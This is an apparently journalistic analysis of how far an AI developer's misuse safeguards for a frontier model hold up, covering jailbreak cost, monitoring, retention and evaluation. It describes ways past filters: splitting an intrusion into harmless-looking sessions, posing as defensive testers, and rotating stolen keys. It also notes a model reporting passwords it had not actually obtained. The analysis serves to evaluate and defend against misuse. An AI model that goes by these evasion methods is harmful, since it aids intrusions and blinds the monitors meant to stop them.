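Anthropic says in the launch post that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It wants to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. It expects its filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Cost can deter attackers who want to make money. At an assumed $100 an hour, the bug bounty's 500 hours per success come to $50,000 for a narrow jailbreak on a fairly simple task. An attacker who can get the same work from an open-weight model for a few dollars has no reason to spend that much on Fable 5. But the cost varies greatly with skill, and AISI found its first jailbreak after a few hours. A government-backed group may also be willing to pay the cost for an exploit it can't get elsewhere.

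The value of delay depends on how quickly the developer reacts. Let F be the time attackers need to find a working jailbreak and R the time the developer needs to notice it and repair the filter. If attackers start on a new jailbreak after each repair, the share of the time in which they have a working one is

R ÷ (F + R)

If F is five days, roughly what Trajectory Labs needed to adapt its Firefox attack, and R is one day, attackers have a working bypass about 17% of the time. If the repair takes two weeks, as it did in June, they have one 74% of the time. Doubling F to ten days would lower that only to 58%, so in this example a faster repair helps much more than a filter that takes twice as long to break.

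The June repair is an imperfect guide to R because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government at the time and had taken the model offline, so attackers had nothing to exploit. The jailbreak was also unusually easy to detect, because the people who found it wrote a report about it. A criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, and R then includes the time Anthropic takes to spot the misuse in its own records.

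## Attacks spread over many sessions and the monitoring meant to catch them

An attacker can also get past the filter without a jailbreak, by dividing a harmful job into parts that each look harmless and asking for them in separate sessions. Researchers call this splitting, or decomposition. Fable 5's filter appears to check one conversation at a time, so it would not assess the parts together.

An attacker breaking into a company might ask for a list of its public web servers in one session, a script that checks whether some passwords still work in another, and help sorting a large customer database in a third. IT departments do all of this in an ordinary week. The pattern only looks suspicious to someone who can connect the three sessions and knows that the user doesn't work for the company.

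### Twenty harmless-looking parts

Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 parts, and each part looks so ordinary that the filter flags it 5% of the time, the same rate as for harmless sessions. If the flags are independent, the chance that all 20 parts pass without one is

0.95^20 = 0.36

A harmless user who runs 20 sessions has the same 36% chance as an attacker of never being flagged. The other 64% of each group get at least one flag, so a flag doesn't help a reviewer distinguish attackers from harmless users. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, so is one flagged user in 10,000.

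A flag also hinders this attacker very little, because Opus 4.8 can often do just as well on a part of the attack simple enough to look harmless.

Counting flags per account helps if the parts of an attack look slightly suspicious. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which the filter flags 10% of the attacker's sessions and 5% of everyone else's, each user runs 20 sessions, and one user in 10,000 is an attacker.

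| Flags needed before someone reviews the account | Attackers reviewed | Harmless users reviewed | Harmless users per attacker reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 64% | 7,300 |
| 2 | 61% | 26% | 4,300 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.6% | 1,200 |

Even the strictest rule sends 1,200 innocent people to review for each attacker, and it misses 87% of attackers. A monitor therefore has to count flags and also compare what the sessions contain, for example to see whether several concern the same target.

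### Studies of splitting

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave a simulated attacker access to a weak model and a stronger, safer one. The weak model generated harmless tasks related to a harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the harmful task using those solutions as examples. One experiment tested this on malicious hacking scripts and another on personalised manipulation. Each weak model succeeded most often with the strong model's help, and these combinations also did better than any of the strong models alone.

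No request to the strong model was harmful, so a filter on that model would have found nothing to flag. But the harmful tasks were small compared with an intrusion that takes days, and the models date from 2024. Today's open-weight models are better at combining the pieces, and they need less help from a stronger model, so attackers have less need to split up the task.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a stronger version of the attack, with more sub-tasks and a trained model to divide up the work. The researchers trained this model only on harmless tasks, so they could learn from the strongest models' answers without triggering any safeguards. Further tests indicated that the attack improved because the model had become better at dividing up work, not because it had become more capable in general.

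The same study found that splitting a question made the results worse when the strong model was willing to answer the whole question directly. An attacker who splits a job to avoid the filter therefore gets less from Fable 5 than someone using Mythos 5 without safeguards.

Splitting attacks over many sessions can increase the remaining harm, as an invented example shows. With the earlier values, the filter blocked 75 of 100 attacks, and the total harm equalled that of 27.5 full attacks. Suppose 25 of the 75 blocked attackers respond by splitting their attacks, each split attack does 60% of the harm of a full one, and monitoring stops a fifth of these attackers. The 25 then cause as much harm as 12 full attacks, up from 2.5, and the total rises to 37.

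### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case of a split attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

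The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and handed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

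Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which no person could do by hand. This suggests that the volume of requests exposed the group more than the content of any single request, and a more patient attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. Detection came too late for some victims, and there is evidence that the group had already given other teams lasting network access, which banning an account would not end.

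The investigation then took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. In one example from the campaign, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. An account not banned until the tenth day would have had time for 40 to 120 such jobs, run one after another.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model would let attackers move faster, leaving monitors less time to catch them.

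### The operation against roughly fifty organisations

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a larger operation, which Anthropic traced to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, probably based in Changsha. The report covers several cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and all the cyber cases involved models less capable than Fable 5.

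The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and government. It took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

A lead agent split the work among many others running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume mid-campaign. Splitting an attack across sessions then takes much less work, because the attacker doesn't have to explain the situation again in each one. Saving this material may also help the defender, since a session that begins by loading a list of targets and stolen passwords no longer looks harmless.

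Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group and added monitoring to detect related activity. In its case study, Anthropic does not say how it first learned of the group or how long the group had been active. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, so at least that part of the operation probably lasted weeks.

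Other cases in the same report give a better idea of the delay. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key (a credential that lets software use a customer's account) for about three weeks. A lone hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Yet in one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

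Monitoring that takes weeks can protect only the later victims of attackers this fast. If an attacker plans to hit one organisation a day for 50 days, a ban after 10 days spares 40 organisations, and a ban after 40 days spares 10. Measured by the share of organisations spared, d in the remaining-harm model is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

These cases can't show what share of attacks monitoring catches, because attackers who were never noticed don't appear in the report. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. It began investigating one of them, a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators.

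### How self-assessment works

Anthropic lists offline monitoring, which means checking conversations after the response has gone out, among the layers that supplement its filters. On 16 October 2026, the company described a new form called self-assessment, in which the model rates the safety of its own conversations.

After each response, Claude receives a hidden instruction to review the whole conversation, including its own answer. It then writes a short note that the user does not see. According to the magazine Business Today, the note can give the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. This self-assessment has been running since June, covers a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

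The check takes little computing because Claude has already processed the conversation when it writes the note. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that it uses about ten extra tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds less than 2% to computing costs. Anthropic's earlier safeguards added about 24%, and OpenAI's can add up to 16%. The low overhead means the check can cover conversations that the real-time filter's probe did not flag, so it may find misuse that the filter missed.

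Self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation but does not block them, so the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews them.

### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% measures how often self-assessment agrees with the expensive classifier, not the share of harmful conversations it catches. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment would flag 78% of those, or 62% of all harmful conversations. It might also flag anywhere from none to all of the 20% that the classifier missed, so its true catch rate could be between 62% and 82%. If the classifier flagged only half of the harmful conversations, the range would be 39% to 89%.

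The expensive classifier can also flag harmless conversations, so self-assessment may be right in some of the cases where the two disagree. If Anthropic used the same classifier to count false positives, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive.

An attack split across many conversations is hard for both checks to catch. If each conversation contains one harmless-looking part, neither check flags it, so the two agree. Self-assessment helps only if at least one part looks suspicious or another system compares the notes from many conversations.

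Anthropic also tested self-assessment on some examples of fraud and cyberattacks that it had removed from the training data. Claude still flagged 90% of them, Prothom Alo reports. This is encouraging, but removing examples from training does not show whether Claude would flag an attack designed to escape detection.

In August, the system flagged more than 100,000 cases of material relating to child sexual abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Counting flags by customer makes misuse this concentrated and openly harmful easy to notice. A careful attacker would produce far fewer flags and could spread them over several accounts.

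### Deliberate attacks on self-assessment

Anthropic's own attack test gives a less favourable result than the 78%. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with real-time blocking.

Self-assessment therefore reduced the success rate by 32% (25 of 79 percentage points), and real-time blocking reduced it by 68% (54 of 79). Since self-assessment doesn't block anything, Anthropic presumably counted flagged attacks as failures. If so, self-assessment flagged about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it had flagged 78% of them, the success rate would have fallen to 17% instead of 54%.

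One likely reason for the difference is that the same model takes part in the conversation and assesses it. If an attacker has led Claude to treat an intrusion as an authorised test, its assessment may well describe the intrusion that way too. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity when users try to evade it.

The two safeguards would work better together. If self-assessment also flagged 32% of the attacks that got past the real-time filter, the attack success rate would fall from 25% to 17%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a request that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other.

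The test suggests a rough ceiling of 0.32 on d for attacks like these. The true value could be lower, because a flag stops an attack only if someone acts on it in time. With b still at 0.75 and w at 0.1, raising d from 0.2 to 0.32 lowers the remaining harm from 0.275 to 0.245.

### Who reads the flags

Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work if people have to read the flags. In the earlier example, 10 million sessions a month include 1,000 harmful ones. If self-assessment flags 78% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the rest, it produces 780 true flags and 99,990 false ones, or about 128 false flags for each true one.

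Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours a month, or 52 people working full time. Axelsson's warning about false alarms applies fully here, because a person must decide what to do about each flag. One person could handle the work if only the 2% of flags with the highest priority were read, but the individual parts of an attack split across sessions would rarely get a high priority.

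Anthropic has reviewed a much larger set of conversations by using a very narrow criterion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting turned off both the blocking of harmful biology content and the logging of flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams.

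That is fewer than one flag per 100,000 chats, few enough for a small team to read. A 1% flag rate on the same chats would have produced 1.3 million flags. The subject was biology, but the episode also shows how offline monitoring can fail. The system had not recorded the filter's flags, so nobody could act on them. Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the raw transcripts.

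### Thirty days of records

Comparing sessions requires keeping them for a while. Many business customers previously had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic analysed their prompts and responses and then discarded them. With Fable 5, it began keeping this data for 30 days. The company's reason, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), is that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so scanning each interaction and immediately deleting it misses the pattern.

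Anthropic says it needs the data for a "meaningful period" but does not argue that 30 days is exactly right. An attacker who knows the limit could split the work into 20 parts and spread them evenly over 90 days, so that a 30-day record would contain only about seven of them at any time. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, but that doesn't help if it never flagged the earlier parts.

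A month of records should be enough to reveal most campaigns of the kind seen so far. The attackers Anthropic has described worked quickly and kept returning to the same targets. Few would have wanted to wait longer than that, because stolen passwords and known flaws lose their value with time. An attacker who slows down to avoid detection will also do less damage in the meantime.

The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers even on its most advanced models. It is also testing a method that would hide customers' prompts from OpenAI while its systems process them. Any monitoring would then have to happen inside that hidden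 process or on the customer's side.

Regulated firms had the most trouble with the rule. According to Help Net Security, many would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material before another company could store their data.

TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then let eligible customers have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the replacement system reached them. By Anthropic's own argument, it could not detect patterns across those customers' sessions in the meantime. Thieves can steal API keys from banks and other large firms, even if the firms themselves are unlikely to attack anyone. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* notes that the 30-day rule still applied to non-enterprise customers.

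### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November 2026. It moves the 30 days of records into the customer's cloud storage, which the customer encrypts with its own keys. Automated systems search the records for patterns across requests. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

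When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the report contains no prompts or responses, so a customer can send it to its usual security software without exposing sensitive text. The report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff cannot read the conversations.

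This arrangement suits cases in which someone has stolen a company's key. The requests may look ordinary one at a time, but the company can tell that its staff didn't make them and can cancel the key immediately. Anthropic would find both harder from the outside.

The arrangement is less effective if the attacker works for the customer, or if the customer's security team has no time to review more alerts. Anthropic's alert tells it that something may be wrong, but it depends on the customer to find out what happened. An attack that uses keys stolen from several companies is even harder to investigate, because each company's records cover only part of it. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report switched between stolen keys so that each key's traffic blended in with its owner's.

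The speed of detection is also uncertain. Metz reports that Anthropic's software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data, but the frequency of the scans matters more than their length. An hourly scan could catch a three-hour intrusion in progress, whereas a daily scan would usually find it afterwards. The customer's staff would then still have to respond.

According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the system covers requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's standard connection for software, but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. Anthropic may keep data from those services under its other rules, and if so can still monitor it. But a monitor that searches only one store of records cannot connect them with activity in another.

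### Bans and new accounts

When monitoring confirms misuse, the usual response is to ban the account. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week on average. It had found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they organise AI agents and tools than for their technical skill, and it extended its probes to look for this behaviour.

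A ban stops an attacker only until they find another way in. Let T be the time before Anthropic bans an account, and G the time the attacker needs to get a new one. If this repeats, the share of the time in which the attacker has access is

T ÷ (T + G)

| Time before the ban (T) | Time to get new access (G) | Share of the time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 59% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% |
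| 1 day | 7 days | 13% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |

The market in stolen access keeps G short. Anthropic describes criminals who keep searching public code and apps for exposed API keys, and brokers who sell the keys. Fraudulent resellers replace each key when it runs out. Other users hide behind foreign phone numbers and rotate accounts. Identity checks on new accounts would slow some of these people but do little against someone using a legitimate customer's key.

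Anthropic can lengthen G by recognising a returning attacker. People who lose an account often keep their tools, servers and saved instructions. After removing the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detection based on how its operators had behaved. An attacker can change all of this too, but that means rebuilding much of the operation instead of just opening a new account.

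A banned attacker can also switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The remaining-harm formula assigns zero harm to an attack that monitoring stops, but an attacker who continues with weaker tools still does a fraction w of the original harm. Correcting for this adds (1 − b) × d × w. With the earlier values of 0.75 for b, 0.2 for d and 0.1 for w, the correction is 0.005. If w is 0.7, which is plausible since the release of GLM-5.3, the correction is 0.035, and monitoring prevents only 30% of the harm from each attack it stops.

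## The record so far and the tests that would settle the question

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that only one of the misuse operations it had disrupted since December 2025 involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That operation was a distillation campaign. The others involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. ThePrint reports that Anthropic blamed seven China-based labs for distillation campaigns and linked the largest to Alibaba, but doesn't say which campaign involved Fable.

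The distillation case shows that Anthropic can detect at least some abuse of its strongest models. But distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, which makes them much easier to spot than someone planning a single intrusion.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts banned up to March 2026. It was published on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out, so it provides no evidence about that model. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not the total number of cyber bans. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second, though Guru, Moix and Klein acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

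Another case came to light in October. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes a gang that attacked more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks. The gang told the models that they were working in a test environment and, if one refused, tried another. The gang doesn't appear to have used Mythos, but the article doesn't name the Claude models involved.

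### Why there are no Fable cases

The lack of cyber cases on Fable has four plausible explanations: the filter stops attackers, attackers prefer other models, Anthropic doesn't see the misuse, or Fable hadn't been available for long enough. All four may be partly true.

If the filter stops attackers, Anthropic's records should show that some of the groups in its case studies tried Fable, were blocked and went back to Opus. Anthropic could check this by matching those groups' accounts against the filter's flags. Many matches would be good evidence that the filter works, while no matches would suggest that the groups never tried Fable.

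They may have had little reason to. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the banned accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Older models can do much of this work. One group in Anthropic's September report, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used only models weaker than Fable. It targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

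Price may also deter attackers, since Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But attackers who use stolen API keys don't pay for their usage, so price can't be the whole explanation.

The CyberCartel case supports the third explanation, that some misuse goes unseen. Straiker, a security start-up, investigated the gang and shared its findings with Anthropic, which then blocked the gang's access. Anthropic may already have known about some of the activity but evidently had not stopped it.

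The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its September report, but that report does not include any operations that Anthropic missed.

Fable 5's short availability may explain much of why the September report contains no cases involving it. The model was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, about 65 of the 274 days the report covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report would normally contain 12 notable cyber cases, spread evenly over the period, and that a tenth of attackers would choose Fable when they could. The expected number of Fable cases is then 0.28, and the chance of seeing none is 75% even without a filter. If half of attackers would choose Fable, the chance is still 24%. Delays in detection raise these chances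 further, because an attack that began in August might not be discovered until autumn.

The record is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, but it does count against the fear that Fable 5's release would immediately lead to many conspicuous attacks.

### Sampling the sessions that the filter lets through

The most direct way to find out what a filter misses is to read a random sample of the sessions in which it didn't fire. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions a month, there are 9.5 million of these. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 of them and find nothing harmful. If a share q of the unflagged sessions were harmful, the chance of this result would be

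(1 − q)^100,000

This falls to 5% when q is about 3 in 100,000, which is the 95% upper bound. Applied to all 9.5 million sessions, it means that the filter missed at most about 285 harmful ones. If it caught 950, then

catch rate ≥ 950 ÷ (950 + 285) = 77%

This sample can't confirm that the good filter in the example catches 95%, but it would expose the poor one. The poor filter misses 900 harmful sessions a month, so the sample would contain about nine on average, and the chance of drawing none is less than 1 in 10,000.

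The figure of 950 must also be estimated from a sample of flagged sessions. Only about one flagged session in 526 is a true hit, so a sample of 20,000 would contain about 38. With so few hits in the sample, the estimated total could be anywhere from roughly 670 to 1,300. At the low end of this range, the minimum catch rate falls from 77% to 70%.

A bigger problem is that reviewers may not recognise disguised misuse, because a session that an attacker has made look harmless to the filter may also look harmless to a person. The next table shows how the result changes if reviewers still find nothing but would recognise only some of the harmful sessions in the sample.

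| Share of missed harmful sessions that reviewers would recognise | Harmful sessions missed, at most | Catch rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All | 285 | 77% |
| Half | 570 | 63% |
| One in ten | 2,850 | 25% |

The developer can measure what share of disguised attacks the reviewers catch by adding known examples to the sample. Without that check, a sample in which reviewers find no misuse may only show that they miss the same attacks as the filter.

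At five minutes per session, 100,000 sessions take about 8,300 hours to read. A language model could do a first pass, although it would need the same check. Reviewers could instead concentrate on sessions that involve security work. If the unflagged sessions included 200,000 of these, finding no attacks in a sample of 20,000 would put the number of missed attacks in that group at no more than about 30, with a fifth of the reading. But the sample would not measure attacks disguised as other kinds of work.

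To catch attacks split across sessions, reviewers could sample users instead of unrelated sessions. If each user runs 20 sessions a month, reading 100,000 sessions would cover a full month for 5,000 users, and reviewers would see the parts of an attack together. The statistical bound would be looser, because even if they found no attackers in the sample, there could still be as many as 300 among 500,000 users.

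Anthropic could draw the sample from the 30 days of records it keeps, but this would leave out customers with zero retention. For a complete sample, Anthropic would also need customers who keep the records in their own cloud to cooperate, because by default it leaves any human review to them.

### Planted attacks on the live system

Sampling depends on someone recognising an attack afterwards. Planted attacks avoid this problem because the testers know the goal and start time of each attack. A developer could hire outside teams to attack networks built for the test, using ordinary Fable accounts. Only a few people at the company would know about the test, so that the filter, the monitoring and the staff who handle bans would respond as usual.

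The tests before Fable 5's launch mostly used a modified Opus 4.8 and looked for ways past the filter, not past the whole system. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from Gray Swan. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that doesn't rule out high-severity ones.

The teams should score each planted attack by whether it achieved its goal, such as copying a particular file from the target network. Scoring individual replies could mislead, because a team might collect 50 useful answers and still fail to break in, or succeed even after the filter had blocked most of its requests.

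Testers also need a good reason to succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards, giving them at least the resources that real attackers would have, and ensuring they own no shares in the company. The developer should also avoid training the filter on the testers' requests, except through its normal process for fixing weaknesses, because the filter could otherwise learn to stop the testers without getting better at stopping other attackers.

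The results would be more useful if the teams also attacked similar networks with Mythos 5, which has no cyber filter, and with the best open-weight model. Suppose 30 attacks with each produce these invented results:

| Tools available to the team | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 24 |
| Fable 5, with other models allowed after a block | 9 |
| Open-weight model only | 6 |

If all the attacks are equally harmful, the remaining harm is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.375, and w, the harm possible without Fable, is 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25. The release therefore adds 0.125. The test measures the combined effect of the filter, the bans and the switch to weaker tools without estimating each one separately.

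Thirty attacks are enough to show that the safeguards make a large difference, because the gap between 24 and 9 is too wide to be chance. But the gap between 9 and 6 could easily be chance, and the teams would need about 290 attacks with each set of tools to detect a difference of that size reliably. A developer might therefore learn from a small test that the filter prevents most of the harm and still not know whether the release adds any.

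Planted attacks can't reproduce everything criminals do. For example, testers can't legally buy stolen API keys, although a willing customer could lend them a key. Clymer and colleagues suggest having experts estimate the effect of illegal methods. Planted attacks also can't replace sampling, because they measure how often attacks succeed but not how many people attempt them.

### Comparing misuse before and after a change

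Anthropic tightened the cyber filter in July and loosened it in September. If the filter prevents misuse, successful misuse of Fable should, all else being equal, have fallen after the first change and risen after the second. Most interventions occur in harmless sessions, so counting them can't show whether this happened. Anthropic would have to compare the number of confirmed attacks before and after each change, using the same monitoring throughout.

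Almost no comparison is possible for July, because the original filter had been in public use for only three days. The users also changed, because many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, but needed usage credits after that.

In September, Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's newest model, days after the open-weight model GLM-5.3 became available. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and a new rule allowed users to look for vulnerabilities with it. Anthropic estimates that it costs about 25% less for typical work. Eligible companies could now use it with zero retention, so Anthropic could no longer see some sessions. If Anthropic detected less misuse of Fable that month, attackers might have switched to GLM-5.3, or more of the misuse might have happened in sessions Anthropic couldn't see.

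Anthropic updated its biology filter in August without changing the model, so a change in confirmed biology misuse would be easier to attribute to the filter. But it would provide little evidence about hacking.

A randomised trial would remove most of these problems. For a month, Anthropic could give half of its accounts the old, stricter filter and half the new, looser one, with the same model, price and monitoring. If it confirmed 50 attackers under the stricter filter and 75 under the looser one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but counts of 5 and 8 would be too small to tell. An attacker with several accounts could also end up in both groups and use whichever filter was easier to pass. The trial would also deliberately give some attackers a looser filter, which is hard to defend unless Anthropic already intends to introduce it.

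Anthropic could avoid that by running a new filter in the background, recording its decisions without acting on them. Reviewers would read only sessions in which the old and new filters disagree. Suppose the new filter would let through 300,000 sessions a month that the old one blocks, and reviewers find three harmful sessions in a sample of 10,000 of them. Switching to the new filter would let through about 90 more harmful sessions a month, with a plausible range of 19 to 263. Anthropic would have this estimate before the change took effect, but it wouldn't account for attackers who later adapt to the new filter.

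### Attacker cost and time until detection

Even if attackers can get past the filter, the effort may not be worthwhile. Evaluators should record the hours, accounts and money that each successful planted attack takes, including the failed attempts before it, and compare them with what the same attack takes using other tools. If an attack costs $20,000 with Fable and $5,000 with an open-weight model, most criminals will choose the open-weight model, and doubling Fable's cost to $40,000 would change very little. If only Fable can carry out the attack, the cost of getting past the filter may stop some of them.

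Published detection times are probably too optimistic, because they come only from attackers who were caught. Planted attacks avoid this bias. Suppose monitoring detects 12 of 30 planted attacks within a day and 9 more within ten days, but never detects the other 9. The median delay is a day or less for the 21 detected attacks, but between one and ten days for all 30.

Evaluators should also record how much of the attack was complete when it was detected. An alert after three hours is soon enough if the attack takes a week, but too late if the data has already left the network.

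### From test results to expected harm

These measurements don't determine whether a model is safe enough to release. To make that judgment, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous task, from control cases, in which the developer accepts that it can but argues that the safeguards prevent misuse.

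Anthropic used something close to an inability argument to defend itself after the Amazon jailbreak, by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. That argument can't work for Fable 5 as a whole, because without its filter Fable 5 writes exploits that weaker models can't. It therefore needs a control case, which has to show that the safeguards contain misuse even though the model is capable of it.

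The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check it. Stating that a filter triggers in under 5% of sessions doesn't satisfy the first step, because it specifies neither an attacker nor a harm.

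Clymer and colleagues show how to turn test results into an estimate of harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long an attacker is willing to work. In this model, the safeguards waste some of that time. If an attacker has to spend a week getting past the filter for every week of useful work, two weeks with the filtered model achieve only as much as one week with the unfiltered model. In general,

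chance with filter after (working time + evasion time) = chance without filter after working time

The following table applies this to invented figures, with one week of evasion for each week of work.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without Fable | With unfiltered Fable | With filtered Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 10% | 40% | 18% |
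| 12 weeks | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | | 8% | 29% | 15.4% |

With 100 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, attackers would do $8 million of damage a year without Fable, $15.4 million with a filtered Fable and $29 million with an unfiltered one. The filtered release adds $7.4 million a year, and the unfiltered release adds $21 million. If the developer had set its limit on added damage at $10 million a year, it could release the model only with the filter.

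Planted attacks would measure the evasion time and the chances of success, and sampling would help estimate the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately in their example, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Each ban then adds to the evasion time.

The estimate would need regular updates, because a single jailbreak can reduce the evasion time to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep searching for jailbreaks after the release and that the developer respond within a month if the predicted risk gets too high, by restricting access if necessary. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so a one-month response was fast enough. However, the one-month deadline is a placeholder,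 and the three-month result depends on the values they chose.

This model fits hacking poorly because it covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The ShinyHunters criminals took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and state-backed groups have far more money and skill. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to fast attacks, and they leave this problem open.

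Hackers also have many ways to cause harm, so no set of test tasks can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get those tasks past the filter, they probably can't get more obviously harmful ones past it either. The Amazon jailbreak supports this choice, because it worked by resembling routine coding.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this safety case as one option among several and suggests that some developers may need stricter limits. At present, the developer largely decides how much added harm is acceptable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by Boston 25 News, objects that AI companies make such judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

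### What developers publish and what outsiders could check

Anthropic publishes more about its safeguards than a single trigger rate, but its figures don't answer the main questions about misuse.

| Question | What Anthropic has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the cyber filter fire? | A ceiling for all filters at launch, and relative reductions since | The current rate for the cyber filter alone |
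| How many attacks does it stop? | Results from test requests and hired attackers | The catch rate in live use |
| How common is misuse? | Selected cases and a study of some banned accounts | The overall number of confirmed attacks |
| How quickly does Anthropic react? | Delays in a few cases | The range of delays across all cases |

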